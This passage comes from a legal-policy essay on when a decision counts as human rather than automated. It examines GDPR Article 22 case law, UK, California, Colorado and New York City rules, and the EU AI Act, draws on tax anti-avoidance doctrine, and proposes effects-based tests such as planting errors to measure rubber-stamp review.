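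Few of these laws reserve decisions for humans outright. Most impose duties, such as warning people or letting them appeal, when a decision is automated. An organisation therefore saves money if its decisions count as human, which gives it a reason to add a manager who clicks "confirm".

### Article 22 and the reviewers at Uber

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court reads this right as a ban that applies whether or not anybody complains. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still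 demand human intervention and contest the decision.

The firm in the dismissal example seems to have an easy defence in the word "solely", since each of its dismissals includes a human click. Uber tried a similar defence in Amsterdam. It had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case. The drivers argued that no human had meaningfully intervened, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the software's findings.

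In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers. According to the London barristers at Fountain Court Chambers, it found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The lower court had accepted Uber's argument about the same reviews. In linked judgments, the appeal court also sided with Ola Cabs drivers who had asked about the company's use of a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile".

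The court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. An employee who cannot find out how a dismissal happened can hardly show that the review was symbolic. Six months later, a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

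The Amsterdam ruling resembles the company residence cases, in which a real board met and signed but did not decide. It also has a similar weakness. Two courts disagreed about whether the same human reviews were genuine, so a company designing such a review cannot be sure in advance that it will count as genuine.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since rewritten it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated unless it had "meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The same definition now applies to the police and other law enforcement bodies.

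The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*. Involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It is not meaningful if the person applies the system's output without properly considering whether it is appropriate.

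A manager who thinks about every dismissal but doesn't understand the score fits neither description. She would probably count as having decided under the *Laerstate* scale from the residence cases, which accepts ill-informed decisions. The ICO's mention of competence suggests a stricter standard, closer to the OECD's test of control over risk.

On 31 March 2026, the ICO published a report applying its test to recruitment, based on contact with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. The ICO concluded that, in practice, the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

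One ICO case study describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers, and she has been trained to review all the scores. But she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a human clicked to reject each candidate.

This approach judges each decision separately, so one process can produce both human and automated decisions. In the dismissal example, the managers may have thought carefully about the ten employees they kept but barely considered the 990 they dismissed. If so, their thought about the ten would not make the 990 dismissals human decisions. The firm also could not rely on the experts who helped design the scoring system, because the ICO does not count work done long before a decision about a particular person as human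 involvement in that decision.

A British employer that fails the test may still be acting lawfully, because the ICO lets employers either involve people meaningfully or automate the decision with safeguards. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act, the safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result. An employer that wrongly calls its process "decision support" gets the speed of automation without providing these safeguards.

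EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the ICO's guidance addresses only "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. The group has a point, because an employer whose managers think briefly about each score does not have to provide any of these safeguards, however much the score sways them. The guidance was still a draft when the ICO published the recruitment report. Ministers can also make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, which could settle some doubtful cases.

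California's privacy agency adopted a similar test in 2025. Its regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in important matters including dismissal. A business avoids them only if a person does all of the following:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
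- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that wording, so the technology's influence on the human now matters much less under the test. A manager who follows a score in 99% of cases can now keep her employer outside the rules if she understands the score and analyses the file each time. From 1 January 2027, covered businesses must, with some exceptions, give notice, explain how they used the technology and offer an opt-out.

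The manager whose screen shows only a name, a recommendation and a button would fail the test in both Britain and California. If she instead sees a short summary and considers whether the system is wrong, she has a fair case in Britain that she made the decision. In California she would also need to show that 40 seconds was enough to analyse the relevant information, which is hard if the employee's file is 20 pages long.

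### A credit score that counted as a decision

Eight months after the Uber ruling, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided a different kind of case under Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also said that it only supplied information, and that the companies buying its scores made the decisions.

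In variant C, the dismissal firm buys its score from an outside vendor, which would make the same argument. The court rejected that argument in three steps, which follow the conditions in Article 22.

There had to be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness. The decision also had to be based solely on automated processing. Because the court treated the score as the decision, and software had produced the score, this condition was met whatever a bank clerk did afterwards. Finally, the score had to affect the woman significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score played a "determining role".

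The judges refused to treat the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision because, with three parties involved, that reading would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22" and leave a gap in people's protection. The agency would not have to explain its score, since it would not count as having made a decision. The bank might owe an explanation, but it generally would not have the information to give one. The division of work between the two companies would thus leave the borrower unable to find out why she was refused.

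This is close to the purposive reading in *Gregory v. Helvering*, where the judges asked what Congress meant by a "reorganization". But the Court of Justice did not ask why SCHUFA and the banks had divided the work, and its reasoning does not depend on their wanting to escape Article 22. It also kept the steps separate, where an American tax court might have combined them, and found another decision before the bank's. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Article 22 therefore binds the credit agency as well as the lender.

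Whether the vendor has made a decision now depends a good deal on how strongly the customer relies on the score, and the court set no minimum percentage. Suppose the vendor in variant C sells the same score to two firms. One dismisses 99% of the people the score marks out, and the other dismisses 30% of them after its managers have considered several other factors. The vendor has probably made decisions about the first firm's employees but not about the second's, although its software did the same work for both. It may not know how its customers use the score unless it asks them.

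Like any confirmation rate, the phrase "in almost all cases" does not show whether bank clerks studied the applications. This hardly mattered for the court's purpose, since an explanation and some safeguards are useful to borrowers either way. But a court enforcing the invented dismissal statute would have to find out whether a person had studied the case.

### The AI Act's exemption for systems with little influence

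The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended for decisions about dismissing people. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must be intended to do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
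- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, so this rule alone would probably disqualify the dismissal firm's scoring system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the exemption from the high-risk category narrowly. A provider, roughly the company that develops a system, cannot avoid the category "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. High-risk systems are already required to have human oversight, so it would make little sense for oversight to exempt them. The amount of human involvement matters only as evidence of how modest the system's task is.

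The draft also addresses two of the dismissal firm's tricks almost directly. In variant A, the firm relabels the output a "recommendation". The Commission considers a system preparatory only if it supplies general information, such as references to the relevant law. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluates the case plays "a decisive role". In variant B, the firm divides the work among four systems. The Commission would assess such "split architectures" as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, even if some of them would be exempt alone. This is much like the end-result test in American tax law, but it does not require proof that anyone planned the result.

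Functions that are separable from the decision and do not feed into it can stay exempt. The system that drafts dismissal letters might qualify if the firm could show that the letters played no part in choosing whom to dismiss. The firm could not make that argument for the scoring, ranking and cut-off systems.

Variant C is harder because the category depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the test depends partly on labels. A provider could say that its score is meant for planning staff training, but the European Commission would not accept that disclaimer if the provider's examples or marketing promoted use in dismissals. If the provider is sincere and the firm uses the score to dismiss people anyway, the firm has changed the system's purpose and may take on the provider's duties.

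Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, though they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

Courts have had little chance to test any of this. The draft guidelines, which the Commission opened for comment until 23 July 2026, are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for high-risk systems in employment were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

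Even then, the Act will not determine who made a particular decision, which is the question under the invented statute. It classifies some systems as high-risk, and those are lawful if their provider and user meet their obligations.

### Colorado's two tests

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay it.

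The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers systems based on their influence on a decision, and human review matters only later. Software "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law lists constraining, ranking, scoring and recommending as ways to do so.

Because the law lists recommending and ranking as ways of affecting the outcome, a regulator can probably rely on how the firm used the software. Without that list, the firm could argue that the output affected nothing because the managers would have dismissed the same 990 people anyway. The regulator would then have to work out what the managers would have decided in each case without the software. A lawyer might still insist on proof that the software changed the result.

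A firm that uses such software must tell people about it. If the decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which requires a reviewer who:

- has the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in how to conduct the review
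- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This is the most demanding description of a human decision in any of these laws. A manager who reads only a short summary would not meet it if the employee's file was available, because a summary is not primary evidence. The words "does not default" will be harder to apply, since a reviewer who upholds nearly every dismissal may be defaulting to the software or may agree with it.

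The requirement applies only when somebody asks for a review, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a fifth of the 990 dismissed employees ask, and a proper review takes half an hour. The firm would need

$$990 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 99 \text{ hours}$$

of reviewers' time a month. It might argue that this is unreasonable. The other four-fifths of the dismissed employees would get no careful review at all. They could not sue under the law either, because only the attorney general enforces it.

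Colorado's law also covers the vendor in variant C. A company that sells such software, or a component meant for it, must describe the software's intended uses, known limits and types of training data, and give instructions for human review where that applies. These duties address the gap that worried the Court of Justice in *SCHUFA*, where the bank relied on a score it could not explain. The vendor can still withhold trade secrets, so the explanation may be incomplete.

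### New York City and employers who judge themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only software used to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretionary decisions about whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

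The city's consumer and worker protection department defined that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law does not cover an employer whose managers give a score and an interview equal weight.

An employer can easily rearrange weights to argue that its software isn't covered. If it combines scores from five programs and gives each a weight of 20%, no program outweighs another, so the employer could argue that none is covered, even though software produces the whole result. The department could reply that the combined score is itself an output, and that the employer relies on nothing else. The definition does not settle that dispute as clearly as the Commission's draft does for split systems.

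Most employers never have to argue that the law doesn't apply to them, because they decide that for themselves and need not tell anyone. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

These counts do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have concluded that a human still had enough say in the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

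The city also had trouble enforcing the law. New York's state comptroller published an audit of its enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

New York City's test is meant to turn on the software's influence, but in practice it depends largely on the label, because an employer that calls its software an aid to human judgement will rarely have to prove it. Employers may mislabel their software sincerely, as suggested by the British employers who mistook their automated rejections for "decision support". The ICO discovered those mistakes by examining what the hiring managers did, whereas the public in New York can see only that a document is missing.

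### The dismissals under each test

The table assumes that each law applied to the firm's dismissals, and that in variants A, B and C the managers click without considering whether to refuse. In the last column, trained managers instead study every file and still agree with the system 99% of the time. "Caught" means that the test would treat the software as making the decision, or as influencing it enough to trigger the law's duties.

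| Test | Mainly examines | A: new label | B: four systems | C: vendor's score | Careful managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as in the Uber ruling | Review | Caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Article 22, as in *SCHUFA* | Influence | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught, with duties for the vendor | Possibly caught |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Influence, judged from the stated purpose | Caught | Caught, except perhaps the letters | Caught, unless the vendor hides the purpose | Caught |
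| Britain, 2025 Act | Review | Caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| California, 2025 regulations | Review | Caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Influence | Caught | Caught | Caught, with duties for the vendor | Caught |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Weight of the output, as the employer sees it | Caught on paper, often missed in practice | May be missed | Caught on paper, often missed in practice | Depends on the weights |

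The tests of review catch all three variants because they look at what the manager does, which stays the same when the firm renames the output, divides the software or buys the score elsewhere. A firm trying to get around such a test would do better to make the review look more serious, for instance by training managers to read every file and then giving them no time to do it. The manager in the ICO's case study had been trained to review all the scores.

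*SCHUFA* fits variant C best. The court was worried about a gap in protection when two companies are involved, whereas variants A and B involve only one, which could explain its own software. The court's broad reading of "decision" would probably cover those variants too, but a firm could argue that the risk of circumvention was smaller.

Tests of influence are harder to evade with a show of human review, but they also cover decisions that managers considered carefully. This does little harm in Colorado, where the firm owes the affected employees a notice and perhaps a second review. If the invented statute used the same test, it would forbid 990 dismissals that managers had properly considered. Colorado's legislators avoided that result by using influence to decide when people get protection and a strict test of human review to decide what protection they get.

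## A test based on purpose

Under most of these laws on automated decisions, an organisation's reason for setting up its process hardly matters. General anti-avoidance rules in tax make the reason part of the test. A legislature could do the same for delegation limits by requiring courts to disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to escape a limit and the result defeats the limit's aim. Nobody seems to have tried such a rule on AI decisions, so the evidence on how it would work comes mostly from tax.

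The rule is attractive because it could reach schemes that no legislator foresaw but leave alone a firm that buys software for ordinary reasons. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Firms that set out to escape a delegation limit leave evidence of that purpose.
2. Most arrangements that defeat a limit are ones that somebody set up to escape it.
3. A court can work out what the limit is for.
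4. Disregarding the arrangement puts right what went wrong.

"Purpose" here means both the firm's reason for its arrangement and the legislature's reason for its limit. A court needs evidence of both and would look for each in a different place.

### The firm's purpose

Some firms would leave plenty of evidence of their purpose. In variant A, the software's change log would show when the firm relabelled the output a "recommendation" and what else changed that day. If the firm changed only the label, a week after a regulator's letter, the statute is the only plausible reason. A court could accept that the firm needs its software but find that only the statute explains the label, much as the High Court of Australia treated the loan in *Hart*.

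Design documents and internal messages can also help, because a complicated scheme takes planning, as Project Soy did. Legal advice might reveal even more, but it is confidential in most countries, so a regulator usually sees it only if the client agrees.

*A Note on Tax Shelters*, by Chirelstein and Zelenak, describes the opinion letters that promoters supplied with American tax shelters. The letters usually ran to forty or fifty pages and almost always concluded that the taxpayer would "more likely than not" win in court. Taxpayers paid for them as protection against penalties. A firm that expected a test of purpose could order a similar memo saying that its software makes dismissals faster and more consistent, and could tell its staff not to mention the statute in writing. The best-advised firms would then leave the least evidence that they meant to avoid the statute.

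Most firms, though, would have nothing to hide, because they adopt AI to save time or money. Suppose a proper review of a dismissal takes half an hour. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations a month would take the managers 500 hours, while confirming them in 40 seconds each would take about 11. An executive could truthfully say he wanted to save 489 hours. But those hours are the human consideration the statute requires, so a regulator could just as truthfully say the executive wanted to escape the statute.

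Tax judges have an easier job because the tax a company saves and the profit it makes are separate sums. If a deal loses money before tax but saves millions in tax, a judge can infer the motive. For the dismissal firm, the saving on managers' time is both its commercial gain and its gain from avoiding the statute, so a judge has no second figure to compare it with.

Most arrangements that defeat a limit may not be deliberate. Two firms might use identical software to dismiss employees, with managers who click to approve without considering whether to refuse. One bought the software years before the statute to cut costs. The other bought it last year, after an executive wrote that it would keep the firm clear of the new law. The rule would apply only to the second firm, though employees of both lost their jobs without a human decision. The first kind of firm may be much more common. Kulveit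 and colleagues expect humans to lose influence largely through ordinary competition, which a rule about bad motives would not cover.

The legislature could treat any wish to save on human review as a purpose of escaping the limit. But then nearly every buyer of such software would meet that half of the rule, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on the limit's aim.

### Tax scholars on motive

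Tax scholars disagree about how much a taxpayer's motive should matter. One reason for doubt is that judges often let purely tax-driven deals stand. *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters* (Weisbach, 2001) lists American examples, including *Chamberlin* (1953). In that case, a company gave its shareholders preferred stock, on which they owed no tax at that point. Two days later, after long negotiations, they sold nearly all of it to two insurance companies, and the parties expected the company to buy it back within seven years. The shareholders had in effect received cash from the company, but they reported capital gains instead of ordinary income. The court accepted this, and Congress had to change the law.

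Weisbach thinks that for every ruling that puts business purpose above tax motive, there is "an equal and opposite" one. He proposes a strong general standard that overrides the detailed rules when they produce perverse results, but he doubts that a single formula can separate tax shelters from other deals.

Chirelstein and Zelenak would drop motive for one large class of shelters. They point out that nearly every shelter includes a remote chance of profit. The taxpayer can say that "he felt lucky that day", and he passes a test of purpose if the judge believes him.

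Their main example is a scheme that Merrill Lynch sold to the consumer products company Colgate-Palmolive. The two companies formed a partnership with a Dutch bank, and the partnership bought $175 million of notes and immediately sold them for $140 million in cash plus future payments that varied with interest rates. A tax rule spread the $175 million cost evenly over six years, so the partnership subtracted only about $29 million from the cash in the first year and reported a gain of about $111 million. Most of this gain belonged to the bank, which owed no American tax. After the bank left, the partnership sold the right to the future payments for about $35 million and reported a loss of about $111 million, nearly all of it Colgate's. After subtracting its share of the earlier gain, Colgate had a tax loss of roughly $90 million, though it had got back almost everything it put in, apart from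 fees. An appeals court rejected the scheme by only two votes to one.

Chirelstein and Zelenak propose barring taxpayers from deducting a loss that substantially exceeds the measurable fall in their net worth. Colgate's $90 million loss would fail this test by simple arithmetic, and no judge would have to ask why the company made the deal.

They would still need to know what Congress wanted, because they would allow artificial losses that Congress clearly contemplated. For example, somebody who gives away shares that have risen in value can often deduct the full value without paying tax on the gain. Lederman (2010), in *W(h)ither Economic Substance?*, also prefers Congress's purpose to the taxpayer's. She argues that judges turned a doctrine about what Congress intended into one that taxpayers can easily manipulate, and that judges should return to the law's intent.

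Dismissals have no obvious equivalent of net worth, since nobody records how much a human decided. A court that stopped considering the firm's motive would therefore depend even more on knowing what the limit is meant to achieve.

### The law's purpose

Tax judges can usually start with what a provision was meant to tax. In *Gregory*, they knew that Congress taxed dividends, so they could use the tax on an ordinary dividend as a baseline for judging what Evelyn Gregory paid.

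Even in tax, the baseline can be hard to find. Choi (2022), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, argues that statutory purpose often cannot separate shelters from planning that lawyers accept. For example, American law lets many companies choose their tax classification by ticking a box on a form. Choi thinks a strict purpose test would invalidate these choices, although lawyers widely regard them as legitimate. He argues that general principles of tax law do not solve the problem either, because Congress wrote the tax code piece by piece as a series of political compromises. He would have tax agencies make open policy judgements in advance and courts mostly apply settled doctrines afterwards. Zelenak (2023), in *When We Talk About Tax Shelters*, defends legislative purpose against this criticism but also gives weight to expert judgement.

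A court applying a delegation limit would have less evidence of the legislature's purpose. The text of the invented dismissal statute gives no reason for its requirement. The legislature may have wanted accountability, accurate decisions or continued human power, and a court would assess variant A differently under each aim.

If the aim is accountability, variant A may not defeat it. A named manager confirmed each dismissal, so the employee knows whom to hold responsible. The new label helps slightly, because a manager who receives a "recommendation" cannot easily claim that somebody else had already decided. The answer changes if accountability means that somebody must be able to explain the dismissal, because a manager who spent 40 seconds on it probably can't.

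If the aim is accuracy, the answer depends on the software. Leave aside the ten refusals and suppose that 2% of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Without any real review, the firm makes 20 mistakes. Suppose that managers who studied every file would catch half of the errors but would also wrongly keep 3% of the employees whom the firm had good reason to dismiss. They would make

$$10 + 0.03 \times 980 \approx 39 \text{ mistakes}$$

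so careful review would roughly double the total. If 20% of the recommendations were wrong, the same managers would reduce the mistakes from 200 to 124. Variant A would therefore defeat the aim with the worse software but not with the better one, and a software update could change the result. A legislature that cared only about wrongful dismissals would want the review in both cases, since it halves them.

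If the aim is to keep humans in power, variant A defeats it however accurate the software is, because the software's judgement settles 990 outcomes a month. Managers who ignored the software and dismissed people on a hunch would satisfy this aim but probably defeat the aim of accuracy.

Under the approach in *Canada Trustco*, a regulator who could not show the legislature's aim would lose, because the firm would get the benefit of the doubt. Legislators could prevent much of this doubt by stating the aim in the statute. They might write that a human must decide so that somebody who understands the case can refuse.

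A judge could also avoid the problem by treating the human decision as an end in itself. She would focus on the word "decide", much as Learned Hand focused on "reorganization", and ask whether the manager had considered refusing. This would work, but it makes the firm's motive irrelevant. If no human decided, the firm has broken the statute whatever its motive, and a rule that also required a bad motive would only give it another defence.

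### Splitting services under the Digital Markets Act

The EU already has a purpose-based clause against one kind of avoidance by technology companies. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law, puts special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. In one of its tests, the law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. A company with 60 million users might therefore try to split its service into two with 30 million users each.

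Under Article 13(1) of the Digital Markets Act, as summarised in the European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), a company cannot prevent the Commission from designating it as a gatekeeper by splitting its services "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. The words "in order to" make the company's purpose part of the clause.

In the same decision, the Commission treated Apple's app stores as a single service. Apple had argued that it ran five separate stores, for iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple TVs and Apple Watches, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. Apple challenged the decision in the EU General Court and lost on this point in July 2026 (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026). According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges reasoned that all five stores serve the same purpose, connecting app developers with users. The differences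 Apple relied on came mainly from the devices.

In that ruling, "purpose" means what the stores are for, not what Apple was trying to achieve. A test of Apple's motive would have been awkward because Apple opened its Mac store in 2011, more than ten years before the Act.

Apple also claimed to have five operating systems and three versions of its Safari browser, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Apple seeks to challenge its designation under the DMA* (2023). The Commission's current list counts the App Store and Safari once each but the iPhone and iPad operating systems separately. Apple presumably had the same motive for each argument, so the different results seem to depend on what the services do.

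The clause has little enforcement history. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Two ended in fines (for Apple and Meta), one closed without a finding of non-compliance, and four were still open. None appears to rest on Article 13(1). Apple's €500 million fine, for instance, was for breaching Article 5(4), which concerns app developers' freedom to direct customers to offers elsewhere (European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025)).

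This does not show that the clause is useless, because it may have discouraged companies from splitting services, and formal decisions of any kind have become rarer. Küsters calculates in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* that formal decisions fell by 37% after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, although overall enforcement activity rose by 18%.

A clause like Article 13(1) would suit a numerical cap on delegation. Suppose a statute let each AI system decide up to 100 dismissals a month, and a firm divided its 1,000 cases among ten copies of the same program. A court could disregard the division because the copies have no plausible use except to avoid the cap. In variant B, the scoring, ranking and cut-off systems all help to produce one list of people to dismiss, so a court that followed the Apple ruling could treat them as one system without finding out why the firm had separated them.

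### Renaming, splitting and penalties

Disregarding an arrangement works well in tax because the authority can then calculate and charge the tax that the taxpayer avoided. It achieves less for the dismissals. If a court disregards the new label in variant A, the regulator still has to prove that the managers' confirmations are rubber stamps. If the court disregards the confirmations too, 990 people have lost their jobs unlawfully, and nobody knows which of them a careful manager would have kept. The court might order the firm to decide each case again, but it could not work out the right decisions itself.

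A rule based on purpose is thus a poor main test of who decided. It is better at catching deliberate renaming and splitting, because efficiency does not explain them. A new label saves no time, and running ten copies of a program to stay under a cap does nothing useful that one copy couldn't. A regulator could also act as soon as the firm made the change, without waiting months for records of how the managers behaved. The rule is less reliable for variant B, since engineers often divide software to test each part. Variant C would often escape it because a vendor's lower price is a genuine reason to buy.

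Purpose is also useful for setting penalties. American tax law has long set a lower penalty for a substantial understatement of tax (20% of the unpaid tax) than for fraud (75%). Lack of intent also reduced the penalties in the British case about Cogefin.

A delegation limit could work the same way. Any firm whose managers did not really decide would have to change its process, but only a firm that had set out to escape the limit would pay the heaviest fine, not one that had slowly come to trust its software. The regulator could then protect employees even without evidence of motive.

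## A test based on effects

A test based on effects depends only on what the software's recommendations change, not on the firm's reasons. One simple rule is that an AI system decided a case if the outcome would have followed its recommendation, whatever it recommended. Suppose a manager dismisses an employee after the system recommends it. The system decided the case if she would have kept him had it recommended that, but not if she would have dismissed him either way.

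The rule depends on what the manager would have done with the other recommendation, which nobody sees in a real case because she receives only one. In *PepsiCo*, Australian judges had to guess what agreement two companies would otherwise have signed, but a regulator can change a recommendation and watch what managers do.

### Measuring influence

A system's influence is the share of cases in which reversing the recommendation reverses the outcome. To estimate it, a regulator could take 200 files and attach a recommendation to dismiss to 100 of them, chosen at random, and a recommendation to keep to the rest. If managers dismiss 95 people from the first group and five from the second, the influence is about

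$$0.95 - 0.05 = 90\%$$

as long as managers rarely do the opposite of what the system recommends just because it recommends it.

The regulator does not need to know who deserved to be dismissed, which helps because some decisions have no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice.

The measure distinguishes careful managers from overloaded ones, although the two looked identical in Aghion and Tirole's model. The system's influence is close to zero for managers who study every file and 98% for those who study one file in fifty.

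Researchers who study AI advice have found the same problem with agreement rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, notes that agreement alone does not show how the advice affected people. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first view already matches the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI. When there is no first answer, it compares people who got advice with people who did not.

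A firm could copy the first method by making managers record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. They would then have to study each file, which is the work the firm bought the software to avoid.

### Two firms that each confirm 990 recommendations

A simpler test uses files where the right answer is clear. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each confirm 990 of 1,000 recommendations a month. At each firm, a regulator picks 50 employees whom any competent manager would keep, changes the recommendation for each to "dismiss", and puts the altered files in the queue. Alder's managers catch four of these planted errors (8%) and Birch's catch 42 (84%).

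Sampling error in a sample of 50 is too small to explain this gap. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2% to 19% for Alder and from about 71% to 93% for Birch. Only Alder's approvals are rubber stamps. Assuming the managers would have kept all 50 people if the system had recommended it, the system's influence on these files is 92% at Alder and 16% at Birch.

The two firms can have the same confirmation rate because their software differs. Suppose managers refuse only wrong recommendations, and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Alder's managers, who refuse ten recommendations a month, then catch 8% of about 125 wrong ones and miss the other 115. Birch's managers also refuse ten, but from about 12 wrong ones, so they miss two. A rule that counts how often a firm adopts proposals unchanged, as Article 5(5) of the OECD Model does for contracts, would treat the firms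 alike.

A high override rate can mislead too. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. This made them look independent, but about two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. More detailed displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them recognise bad advice.

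The regulator cannot plant errors by inventing employees, because a manager who knows her team would notice. It must also cancel any resulting dismissal before a letter goes out. If the software also writes a summary of each file, the summary has to support the planted recommendation, as it would if the error were real. A manager who sees only the summary would then almost certainly miss the planted error, as she would a real one.

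### Time, files and the freedom to refuse

Other evidence is easier to collect. The time a manager spends on each case limits what she could have read. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes conditions for effective human review, suggests comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. It also suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often the system is wrong, since reviewers who never override a system that sometimes errs are not reviewing it.

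Access to the file also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in drafts of company figures and had an AI model check them. The model caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's financial statement, and all of them when it had nine lookups. The experiment did not involve people, but a human reviewer who cannot open the source can also judge little more than whether the draft looks plausible.

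A regulator should also find out whether managers have the authority to refuse and what happens to them if they do. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to provide control, and argues that reviewers need organisational protection as well as expertise, time, evidence and authority. A manager who can confirm with one click but has to write a page to refuse has a good reason to confirm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring written reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) warns that forms nobody checks become "a stamp with more boxes", which is why the audit is necessary.

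This evidence is better at showing that managers did not decide than that they did. A manager who spent one second on a case, or could not open the file, almost certainly did not judge it, but one who had the file open for 20 minutes may have been away from their desk.

### How readily people follow AI advice

The worry that people defer to machines is much older than chatbots. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people doing flight tasks checked less when they had an automated aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. Researchers call this automation bias. By 2022 Ben Green had argued that when policies require humans to oversee government algorithms, those humans in practice approve the output without real scrutiny.

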